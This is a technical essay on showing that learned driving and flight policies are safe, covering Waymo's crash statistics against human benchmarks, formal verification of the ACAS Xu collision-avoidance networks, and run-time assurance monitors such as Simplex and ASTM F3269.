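| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
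| Rate no higher than the human one, after no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if close to the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Driving to Safety* (2016) estimated how many test miles it would take to show that a fleet is safer than human drivers, and concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety". *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The exact calculation also requires many miles, but not a hopeless number if the fleet is much safer than human drivers. If the fleet's true death rate were 80% lower than the human rate, it would have an 87% chance of two or fewer deaths in 578 million miles, which is few enough to show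 that it is safer than human drivers.

Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied to Kalra and Paddock that crashes might be a more useful measure than deaths. Seat belts and airbags, which driverless cars will still have, prevent many crashes from becoming fatal. By his reading of their graph, a hundred cars could settle the question of crash rates in a year. This is a sensible shortcut, but it assumes that a driverless car's crashes are about as likely to kill as a human's. A count of crashes would give a dented door the same weight as a 2023 incident in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, probably making the injuries worse.

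### Ultra-low failure rates and the Bayesian reply

Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing life-critical software long enough to measure its reliability is impractical. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

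Butler and Finelli examined whether developers could do better by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from a real program whose failure probability had fallen steeply as its first six bugs were fixed. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why testing and repair improve reliability more slowly over time. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early. Those that remain rarely cause failures, so each repair brings less improvement. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse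 than the old one. Testing can rule this out only if the repaired program runs for a long time, so the record from before an update is weaker evidence about the updated program.

The $3/p$ rule leaves out everything learned before the first mile. A Bayesian analysis uses that knowledge to assign a probability to each possible failure rate, then revises those probabilities as the miles accumulate.

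Suppose that simulation and track tests have made engineers 80% sure that a fleet's death rate is below the human rate $p$ of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A simple way to express this is an exponential distribution, in which the probability that the true rate $\lambda$ exceeds $p$ is $e^{-pb}$. Setting this to 20% gives $b$ = 148 million miles. After $n$ miles without a death, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\lambda>p\mid\text{no deaths})=e^{-p(b+n)}.$$

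The prior evidence is equivalent to 148 million failure-free miles, so the engineers need another 127 million, instead of 275 million, to be 95% sure.

The answer also depends on which rates the engineers consider possible. Suppose they assign 80% probability to a rate half the human rate and 20% to a rate 10% above it. The two rates would produce fairly similar records, so the engineers need 238 million clean miles to become 95% sure of the lower one. Someone also has to choose the prior, and an operator that wants to launch has an incentive to choose a favourable one.

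Moderate prior confidence does not solve the 1993 problem either. The zero-failure rule requires 3 billion failure-free hours to show a failure rate below one in a billion per hour. Using the exponential prior, with 80% probability that the rate is already below that target, reduces the requirement to 1.4 billion hours, which is still impractical. If the prior were strong enough to make the test feasible, nearly all the evidence would come from the prior rather than the test.

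### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: about 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes on ordinary streets with a human benchmark for the same places, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | 95% interval for Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
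|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 0.58–0.78 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 0.23–0.37 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.002–0.03 | 0.21 | −95% |

The intervals come from applying the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses, to the 183, 80 and 3 crashes that its percentages imply. Although the last row has only three crashes, the upper end of its interval is about 85% below the benchmark. The intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes, so any error in the benchmark would add to the uncertainty.

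The benchmark starts from police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Crash rates vary widely within a city, so Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Waymo can't make a similar adjustment for driving at night because it has no data on human mileage by hour of day.

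A fleet's record counts its own vehicles that crash, so the human benchmark has to count crashed vehicles too, rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100. US police data average 1.8 vehicles per crash, so a benchmark that counted crashes would make a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers look almost twice as dangerous.

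The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 intersection crashes with injuries, compared with about 404 expected at the human rate. They were in 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, about half the 169 expected, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

The independent study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) also found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than human drivers. It analysed crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Over about 50 million miles, the cars had 64 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%), and injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

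Dividing the record by crash type or city soon leaves too few crashes to support a conclusion. Teoh and colleagues found only three crashes with cyclists, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.38 to 3.7 times the human rate. In Austin, Waymo's overall rate was 3% above the human rate, based on two crashes.

The zero-failure rule is a useful check on small samples. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none. More frequent outcomes are easier to judge. After 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo had statistically significant reductions in both airbag crashes and injury crashes.

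Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because, it says, it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference. It includes deaths in the category of serious injuries. Its total mileage is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure assumes a record without deaths and uses the death rate for all American roads. The IIHS rate for city streets is a closer comparison, at 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. For a fleet that is 80% safer, the exact calculation above requires a distance over which human drivers would have been in 6.3, so Waymo may soon have enough miles for a first statistical result on deaths.

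How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers on freeways is also undecided. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, have prepared human benchmarks for freeways, but the company says its own freeway mileage is still too limited for a comparison.

### Disputes about the comparison

The average human driver may be too low a standard, because that average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Streetsblog (2026) calls it far too low. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Insurance data allow a stricter comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general population and 90% fewer than people driving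 recent cars with modern safety features. Newer cars therefore explain little of the gap, but this comparison still doesn't single out sober, attentive drivers.

The choice of place matters much more. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS use 1.27. Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5 of this gap. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive and IIHS averages over the whole urban area. The two studies also count Waymo's own injuries differently. Waymo finds a 90% reduction in the city, and the IIHS figures imply about 76%. Both reductions are large, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

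A related dispute concerns crashes that never reach the police. Operators of driverless cars must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, and until June 2025 that included almost any contact. Human drivers leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported, so the raw figures can't be fairly compared. Taken at face value, the 372 reported incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars in the IIHS study, or 7.4 per million miles, would make them look nearly twice as dangerous as human drivers.

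Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported. This national estimate may not fit San Francisco or Phoenix, but removing the correction altogether would lower the benchmark from 3.77 to about 2.6 and the reduction in injury crashes from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes, which also fell by 82%.

Teoh and colleagues read the crash narratives and removed incidents too minor for a human driver to report, keeping 159 of 736 across all companies. These judgements are subjective, and many narratives had passages blacked out. As a check, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement, which appeared in 68% of the crashes they had classed as reportable and 16% of the rest. They also kept every doubtful case, which raises the crash count for driverless cars.

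Empty cars complicate the injury figures because crashes involving them put fewer people at risk. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS comparison, 31 involved an empty car. Waymo points out that its figures include injuries to people outside the car and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The similar reduction in airbag crashes suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the difference.

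Some critics ask whether the policy deserves credit for the record, since Waymo's cars can contact a human for help. Waymo replies that its remote staff provide information and do not drive, and that an outside audit found the programme in line with industry practice. That answers whether the car drives itself, but the crash record still covers the whole service, including the remote staff and the separate layer that checks the car's trajectories. Passengers need to know how safe that whole service is, but the record is weaker evidence of how safe the same policy would be with fewer remote staff.

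Waymo also controls much of the evidence. Its employees developed the main benchmarks, and even the IIHS study depends on the mileage that the company chooses to publish. However, federal law requires the crash reports, and Waymo publishes files that let others repeat its calculations. Waymo would have to be exaggerating its mileage more than threefold to cancel the difference that IIHS found, which is hard to believe. A more realistic concern is that the comparison omits some dangerous driving. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed to them, because police data would not count such a vehicle either. Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused a crash, such as passing stopped school buses, for which Waymo had to recall its software.

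### What other operators publish

US operators of automated cars must report crashes but not the miles their cars drive. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo is the only operator that voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage. The federal data for 2021 to 2024 contain 50 crashes of reportable severity for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, including those with a human supervisor, but without mileage nobody outside the companies can tell whether these counts are high or low for the distance driven.

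Researchers can still compare the types of crash each company has, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company in the federal database. The comparison is based on the principle that if one type of crash falls by a larger percentage than the total, its share of crashes falls too. In the IIHS data, 29% of Cruise's driverless crashes were side impacts at right angles, compared with 17% of Waymo's. This might mean that Cruise handled junctions worse, or only that it had fewer crashes of other types and drove mostly in San Francisco. The mix of crash types can suggest where to look for a fault, but two companies with the same mix can have very different crash rates.

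### Before there is a record

A new policy has no record, so the decision to release it has to rest on other evidence. Waymo (2020) reported over 20 million miles of automated driving, of which only 74,000 were driverless. At the rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would have had 0.3 police-reported crashes over 74,000 miles, so even a crash-free record would have shown almost nothing about the policy's safety. After the first million driverless miles, Waymo (2023) counted two police-reportable collisions. The 95% interval was still 0.2 to 7.2 per million miles, and the human rate of about 4 was well inside it.

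Operators release a policy in stages. Waymo starts in a new place with manual driving, then lets the system drive with a safety driver who can take over, and removes the safety driver only after an internal review of all its evidence. Supervised miles reveal less about the system's safety than they seem to, because the safety driver prevents some of the crashes it would have had. Waymo therefore simulates what would have happened without the intervention, but the result depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. Supervision can also fail. In 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed a pedestrian.

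Once vehicles run without a safety driver, expanding service gradually limits how much harm an undiscovered fault can do. After 10 million miles without a serious injury, for example, the zero-failure rule gives a rate below 0.3 serious injuries per million miles with 95% confidence. If conditions and software stay the same, the next million miles should cause at most 0.3 serious injuries on average. That bound may still be higher than the human rate, but it gives the company an estimated limit on the risk of each expansion. Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024.

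Kalra and Paddock recommended that regulators run pilot studies and scheduled reviews, and change the rules as evidence comes in. Outsiders could not carry out such a review for most American fleets today. Teoh and colleagues ask for compulsory mileage reports by month and place, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. They also want crash records that researchers can use immediately, because reading every narrative by hand will not be possible for much larger fleets.

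## Proving properties of the policy

Simulation and service records both sample a policy's behaviour. Distances, angles and speeds vary continuously, so engineers cannot test every input. Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving statements about programs, instead define a set of situations and a requirement. They then either prove that the policy meets the requirement in every situation in the set or find one in which it fails.

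A proof of this kind requires no flight hours or road miles, so engineers can complete it before the policy enters service. Its value depends on the requirement being proved and on the assumptions made about the world. The ACAS Xu networks are the best-studied example of both.

### How a verifier searches a network

The ACAS Xu networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights fixed in training, adds them up, and outputs the total if it is positive or zero otherwise. Once a verifier knows which units output their totals and which output zero, the network reduces to linear equations, and a standard algorithm can quickly determine whether any input breaks the requirement. But each network has 300 units, so there are up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2\times10^{90}$. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is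 NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every network.

Their solver, also called Reluplex, avoids most of the combinations by ignoring the ReLU rule at first and repairing violations as they appear. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls this a "lazy treatment" of the rule.

A small network shows how Reluplex works. It has one input, $x$, and two ReLU units. One unit receives $x$, the other receives $-x$, and the network's output is the sum of the units' outputs. The task is to determine whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every value at zero. The network's output is too low, so the solver raises it to 0.5, and the equations then require the unit that receives $x$ to output 0.5. That unit's total before the ReLU is still zero, which breaks the ReLU rule, so the solver raises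 the total to 0.5 too. The equations now give $x=0.5$ and a total of $-0.5$ for the other unit, which correctly outputs zero. All the constraints now hold, so the answer is yes, and the solver did not have to guess the state of either unit.

The solver uses bounds to prove that something is impossible. Suppose it must check whether the output can exceed 1. Since $x$ is never negative, the unit that receives $-x$ always passes on zero. The other unit passes on at most 1, so the output can't exceed 1 for any of the infinitely many possible inputs. When the bounds don't determine a unit's state, Reluplex splits the problem in two, one for each state, and solves both. On the ACAS Xu networks, after the solver had split on about 10% of the units, bounds often determined the states of the rest.

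One of the ten requirements that Guy Katz and colleagues checked is that the network must advise a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. It applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the network's own aircraft. The intruder's speed must also be at least 960 feet per second and the own aircraft's at least 980. The networks score each advisory and issue the one with the lowest score, so Reluplex searched for an input in this set that gave the lowest score to "clear of conflict", the advisory to do nothing. It found none in any of the 42 networks to which the requirement applies. The search took just under eight hours in total and needed about 1,240 splits per network.

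Reluplex did not prove every requirement. It ran out of time on one that covered almost the whole input range. It showed that another was false by finding an input on which a network disagreed with the original table, and the team planned to retrain that network. Under a third requirement, "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower, but 35 of the 36 networks checked violated it. The team decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. The requirement was at fault there, and a proof can't show that a requirement is badly chosen.

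### From one decision to a whole encounter

A proof that the networks always advise a turn when an intruder is straight ahead does not establish that they are safe. At the speeds in the requirement, the two aircraft cover the last 1,800 feet in less than a second. In that time, a sharp turn of 3 degrees per second moves an aircraft only about 22 feet sideways, far short of the 500 feet needed to avoid a near mid-air collision. A network that gave no advisory until the intruder was 1,800 feet away and then advised a turn would meet the requirement, but the turn would come too late to prevent a near mid-air collision.

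The requirement covers only one input and the advisory that results from it. It does not ensure that the turn is in a helpful direction or that the next advisory will not reverse it. Guy Katz's team recognised this and left it to later work to show that following the advisories avoids collisions. Such a proof has to model the motion of both aircraft and cover the closed loop through a whole encounter, including the switches between networks as the previous advisory changes.

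### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran tried to prove closed-loop safety for all 45 networks and every speed in their intended range. They assumed the most favorable conditions they could: sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. Their results, like all those on the 45 networks, apply only to the early research prototype.

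One method adds a rounding step before each decision. In the coarsest version, it rounds positions to a grid of 500-foot squares, speeds to steps of 100 feet per second and headings to steps of 1.5 degrees. Every situation in a grid cell then leads to the same advisory, so the verifier only has to run the network once per cell. It doesn't have to analyse the network's units, so the method works for any size or type of network.

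The search starts from the collisions and works backwards. Bak and Tran divided all the ways two aircraft can be within 500 feet of each other into 1,267,200 groups, according to position, heading, the two speeds, the last advisory and whether the aircraft were also converging vertically. For each group, the algorithm calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the last advisory was in force. It runs the networks on the grid cells there, keeps the cells in which a network gives that advisory, and then goes back another second. If no cells are left, the policy can never reach that group of collisions. If the search gets back to a separation of more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), beyond which the networks are inactive, the algorithm has found a complete route from an ordinary starting point to a collision.

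Bak and Tran's method usually found a collision in less than a minute. Because rounding could have caused the collision, they replayed the encounter with the original networks and no rounding, and the aircraft again came too close.

In the most worrying case, an aircraft flying at 114 feet per second had already cleared the path of an intruder that was overtaking it at 1,100 feet per second. Without advisories, they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart. The networks advised several right turns that brought the aircraft back into the intruder's path, and the distance fell to 254 feet. Bak and Tran point out that a system can have a good risk ratio and still cause collisions like this one.

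Another failure was probably caused by the way the angle to the intruder is represented, which engineers could fix. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switched from a gentle left turn to a sharp right turn, just as this angle passed from −180 to +180 degrees. The two values represent the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

Simulation would have found some of these problems too. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same ideal assumptions. With both aircraft at the same height, each batch contained about 17 near mid-air collisions, none with the own aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft were also converging vertically, there was only about one near mid-air collision per 21 million simulated encounters, none with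 the own aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the search found one at 964 feet per second.

Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran limited the own aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and halved the grid spacing for position and speed. With these changes, the backward search checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes on a 128-processor server and found no route to a collision. An earlier method took 227 processor hours to analyse a simpler system at one fixed pair of speeds, although it could allow for sensor errors and pilot delay. The backward search took about a minute on the larger networks at the same speeds.

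The result is a proof of closed-loop safety, but a narrow one. A speed of 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, which is faster than airliners cruise, and few uncrewed aircraft fly that fast. The proof also checks the separation only once a second, and two aircraft at the top speed can close by 2,400 feet in that time. Bak and Tran say that known techniques could cover the moments in between. The proof applies only to the networks with rounding, so the original networks could still fail. A manufacturer could solve this problem by installing the rounding step in the aircraft, probably with a small loss of performance.

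### When the model is wrong

The usual objection to a safety proof is that it holds only for its model, whereas real intruders turn, pilots hesitate, and sensors make errors. Bak and Tran accept that their assumptions are strong, but reply that a system should at least be safe under ideal conditions. This is a good defence of their counterexamples, since those collisions happen without a slow pilot or a noisy sensor, but a weaker defence of their safety proof, since a policy that always avoids an intruder flying straight may still hit one that turns.

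Simulation also depends on a model, which is why the risk ratio for TCAS varied so much between encounter models. A proof does not remove errors in the model, but it does rule out a failure within the model going unnoticed because no test sampled it.

Verification can also use a less idealised model, for example one in which both aircraft can accelerate within a range. But if the range is wide enough, some improbable series of movements nearly always leads to a collision, and the policy is then classed as unsafe. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) instead calculates an upper limit on the probability of a collision. It uses open-source networks loosely modelled on the vertical advisories of ACAS X. In its model, the intruder is equally likely to accelerate upwards, accelerate downwards or keep its vertical speed.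 The pilot responds one second late and, after an advisory to climb or descend, has a 20% chance at each step of accelerating the wrong way.

Their method divides the possible situations into cells and uses a network verifier to list every advisory that the network could give somewhere in each cell. It then works backwards in time, as in dynamic programming, but always assumes the worst:

$$P(c)=\max_{a\in A_c}\sum_{c'}T(c,a,c')\,P(c').$$

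Here $P(c)$ is an upper bound on the probability of a near mid-air collision from cell $c$, $A_c$ is the set of advisories possible in that cell, and $T(c,a,c')$ is the probability of moving to cell $c'$ after advisory $a$. If one aircraft's movement could end in several cells, $T$ assigns all the probability to the most dangerous of them, so the true probability of a near mid-air collision never exceeds $P(c)$.

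These overestimates add up when the cells are large. In a simplified version with the intruder's vertical speed fixed, the first calculation gave an upper limit of 1, which every probability satisfies. Using smaller cells in the dangerous areas reduced the limit to 0.027. For the full problem, after about 10 days of computing, Sydney Katz and colleagues could guarantee a probability below 0.0605 from any situation 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

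The 6% chance of a near mid-air collision is an upper limit for the worst possible starting point, with a pilot who often does the opposite of what the system advises. It therefore can't be compared with a risk ratio, which is an average over realistic encounters. The calculation also exposed an error in how the team had generated the networks.

### Safe regions for the ACAS X table

A hybrid system combines continuous motion, such as a climb, with sudden events, such as a new advisory. Mathematicians can prove statements about such systems directly from the equations of motion, without dividing the situations into cells. *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (Mell, Brown and colleagues, 2020) describes how Jeannin and colleagues applied this approach to ACAS X in 2017. They aimed to determine the region of situations in which each advisory is acceptable, so that engineers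 could compare the policy with these regions.

In a simplified example, an intruder is flying level at the same height as the own aircraft, which is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute and reaches that rate immediately. Climbing 25 feet per second, the own aircraft gains the necessary 100 feet of vertical separation in four seconds. The advisory is therefore safe for every combination of starting distance and speed that leaves at least four seconds before the aircraft meet.

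Jeannin and colleagues defined a less strict property called safeability. An advisory is safeable if a later advisory can always still prevent a collision. In the example, the system can stay silent for another second if five seconds remain, because a climb would still work afterwards, but not if only four and a half seconds remain. If every advisory in an encounter is safeable, the aircraft never reach a state where a collision is unavoidable, at least in the model. Checking single decisions can therefore guarantee the safety of the whole encounter, provided that the requirement comes from the equations of motion, unlike the requirement about an intruder straight ahead.

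In 2019, Kyle Julian and other researchers trained networks on a simplified version of ACAS Xa and used Reluplex to search for advisories that were not safeable. They found thousands.

Mell and colleagues, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, designed networks that cannot break such a rule, whatever they learn. With one rule, the design has two parts. $G_0$ is an ordinary network, and $G_1$ is a network whose outputs always obey the rule. The final output is a weighted average,

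$$F(x)=\sigma(x)\,G_0(x)+\big(1-\sigma(x)\big)\,G_1(x),$$

where $\sigma(x)$ is zero inside the region where the rule applies and rises towards 1 far away from it. Inside the region only $G_1$ counts. The guarantee holds before, during and after training.

In the experiment, when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", an ordinary network gave advisories that were not safeable for 0.22% of inputs, and the constrained design gave none. Accuracy fell slightly, from 96.87% to 96.69%, but it rose slightly when the previous advisory was to climb. The main drawback is that the design can need many parts when there are many rules, because each overlap between the rules' regions needs its own part. With $c$ rules there can be up to $2^c$ parts, although many of the overlaps may never occur. Any mistake in the regions also carries over into the design, so the objection about models still applies.

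### Verification in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition, using the same problems and computers of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight participating teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven. α,β-CROWN won in 2026. It calculates bounds for the whole network on graphics processors and splits the problem where those bounds are too loose.

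The 2026 competition still included the ACAS Xu requirements and allowed 116 seconds for each combination of network and requirement. Reluplex had needed more than two days for one of them. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, but it classifies images, and its requirements concern only small changes to particular pictures.

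The closed-loop problems are much smaller. One group contains nine control tasks, each with two to six state variables. Each task comes with a safety certificate, a second network that marks a set of states as safe. The verifier has to prove that no state in the set breaks a safety limit and that the policy always leads from a state in the set to another state in the set. If both are true, a system that starts in the set can never leave it. Combining the policy, the certificate and the equations of motion into one large network allows an ordinary verifier to check a closed-loop property as if it were a single decision.

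Another set concerns the stability of a controller for a simulated quadrotor. Its designers replaced the equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them, because verifiers can handle the network more easily. Any proof therefore applies to the network, and engineers still have to show that the network is close enough to the real aircraft.

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and it includes problems with hidden counterexamples to catch verifiers that wrongly report a proof. Rounding errors are harder to eliminate. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and its developers acknowledged that its results were therefore not fully guaranteed.

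### Planners and cameras in driving

In driving, researchers have obtained guarantees for planners in small, simplified traffic scenes. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, studied a left turn at a junction without traffic lights, with one other car and one pedestrian. They divided positions into steps of 2 metres and calculated the highest achievable probability of completing the turn without a collision for each action in each situation. They then trained a policy by reinforcement learning and let it choose only actions for which this probability was above 0.9999. If no action met this threshold, the car took the safest one.

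| Policy, with one car and one pedestrian | Turns with a collision | Average time steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 3.62% | 42 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.96% | 22 |
| Reinforcement learning with restricted actions | 0.00% | 28 |

The improvement is large, but the guarantee is weaker than the threshold suggests. The calculation for each action assumes that the car will take the safest possible actions afterwards, whereas the trained policy can take a little risk at every step. In the worst case, these risks could add up to about 0.28% over 28 steps. The 10,000 simulated turns don't resolve this, because a clean record of that length only shows that the collision rate is below about 0.03%. Even one collision in 10,000 turns would be poor by human standards. At one such turn per mile, it would mean 100 crashes per million miles, whereas human drivers have about 4 police-reportable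 crashes over the same distance.

The guarantee also depends on a simple model of the other road users. The automated car is given the other driver's route in advance, and the pedestrian walks at about 1 metre per second with random variations. Bouton and colleagues say that the model has to be conservative for the results to hold on a real road. The full problem with all three road users would have had about 23 million states, so they calculated the car's acceptable actions separately for the other driver and the pedestrian, and let the policy use only those that were acceptable for both. A scene with ten other road users, each with a position, a speed and a heading, has more than 40 state variables, compared with at most six in the competition's set of nine control tasks.

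These proofs assume that the planner is given the correct positions of other road users. In a real car, those positions come from a perception system, which is even harder to verify. The inputs of an ACAS Xu network are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can easily write down what "straight ahead and approaching" means. A camera image is a long list of pixel values, and nobody can write down which combinations of values show a pedestrian, so the car needs a trained network to recognise one.

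Researchers therefore usually prove robustness, which means that small changes to a particular image do not change the network's output. The 2026 competition included networks that recognise traffic signs, with three test images for each network. A proof for one of these images covers slightly altered copies of it, but not another photograph of the same sign. In one set of problems, the camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre. Networks that are easier to verify can also be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list two networks that were trained to withstand larger pixel changes. These networks classified only about 57% of ordinary test images correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for about 35%.

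Another approach is to replace the camera with a model of it. For a system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, researchers trained a network to generate the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A verifier can then treat the image generator and the controller as one network with four inputs. The proof covers every image the generator can produce, but a real camera can also capture things the generator never learned to produce, such as a wet runway or a parked truck. Since a proof for the complete driving policy is still far off, some engineers apply these methods to a simpler monitor that can override the policy.

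## Guarding the policy with a simpler monitor

In run-time assurance, engineers let the learned policy drive or fly and add a simpler program that switches to a backup before a mistake becomes dangerous. Only this program and the backup have to be trustworthy, so engineers do not try to show that the learned policy is safe. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls this the most likely way to certify advanced controllers until engineers can prove enough about neural networks.

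The best-known success of this approach is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects human pilots of F-16 fighters. It repeatedly predicts where the jet would go if it rolled its wings level and pulled up. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre automatically. A seminar notice from the University of Houston (2022) describes a student pilot who kept diving while an instructor in another jet called three times for a recovery. At the third call, at 9,000 feet, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the student's jet. The system contains no machine learning, but the same manoeuvre would work if a neural network had failed to pull up.

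### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

A fast, capable controller can run a system while a simpler one, which engineers have thoroughly checked, protects it. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace this idea to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues, who called it the Simplex architecture. In 2001 Sha described it as using "simplicity to control complexity". The US Air Force Research Laboratory called it run-time assurance in 2013, and the standards organisation ASTM International published a first standard on it for uncrewed aircraft in 2017.

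The current edition of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) uses the term "complex function" for anything that its makers did not develop to aviation's usual standards, such as a neural network or a part from a car. A safety monitor watches the output of this function, the behaviour of the whole aircraft, or both. If either becomes unsafe, a switch disconnects the complex function and hands control to a recovery function. An input manager checks incoming data before the other trusted parts use them.

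The trusted parts must meet the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed. For example, if a faulty autopilot could destroy the aircraft, the monitor, switch and recovery function must all meet the strictest level. The developer still has to do the expensive assurance work, but on a smaller program.

Developers also have to show that, for every condition in which the complex function will operate, they have a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing for a condition, they have to build it or prohibit operating the aircraft in that condition.

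Shield AI (2025), which makes autonomous flight software for military aircraft, is building a monitor of this general kind that sits between its Hivemind software and the flight controls. The monitor's ground collision avoidance function first flew in June 2025 on a Cessna 170, a small propeller aircraft.

### When the backup can still take over

The approach depends on the backup being able to reach safety from every state that the monitor permits. A state from which the backup can do this is called recoverable. A state can be safe at the moment but not recoverable, as when a car is heading for a wall too fast to stop.

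Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a popular kind of monitor does not account for this difference. It simulates the untrusted controller a few seconds ahead and switches to the backup only if it predicts a collision in that time. Suppose it simulates three seconds ahead and the backup brakes at 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, it switches 60 metres from a stationary obstacle, and the car needs 50 metres to stop. At 30 m/s, it switches at 90 metres, but the car needs 112.5 metres and hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s.

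A sound monitor checks whether the policy's next action would leave the set of recoverable states. If $R$ is this set, $\pi(s)$ the policy's action in state $s$ and $b(s)$ the backup's, the rule is

$$\text{action}(s)=\begin{cases}\pi(s) & \text{if every state that could follow is in } R,\\ b(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A system that starts in $R$ stays there, because the monitor blocks any policy action that might lead out of $R$, and the backup never leads out, by the definition of $R$. This argument doesn't depend on how the policy works, so it still holds after retraining.

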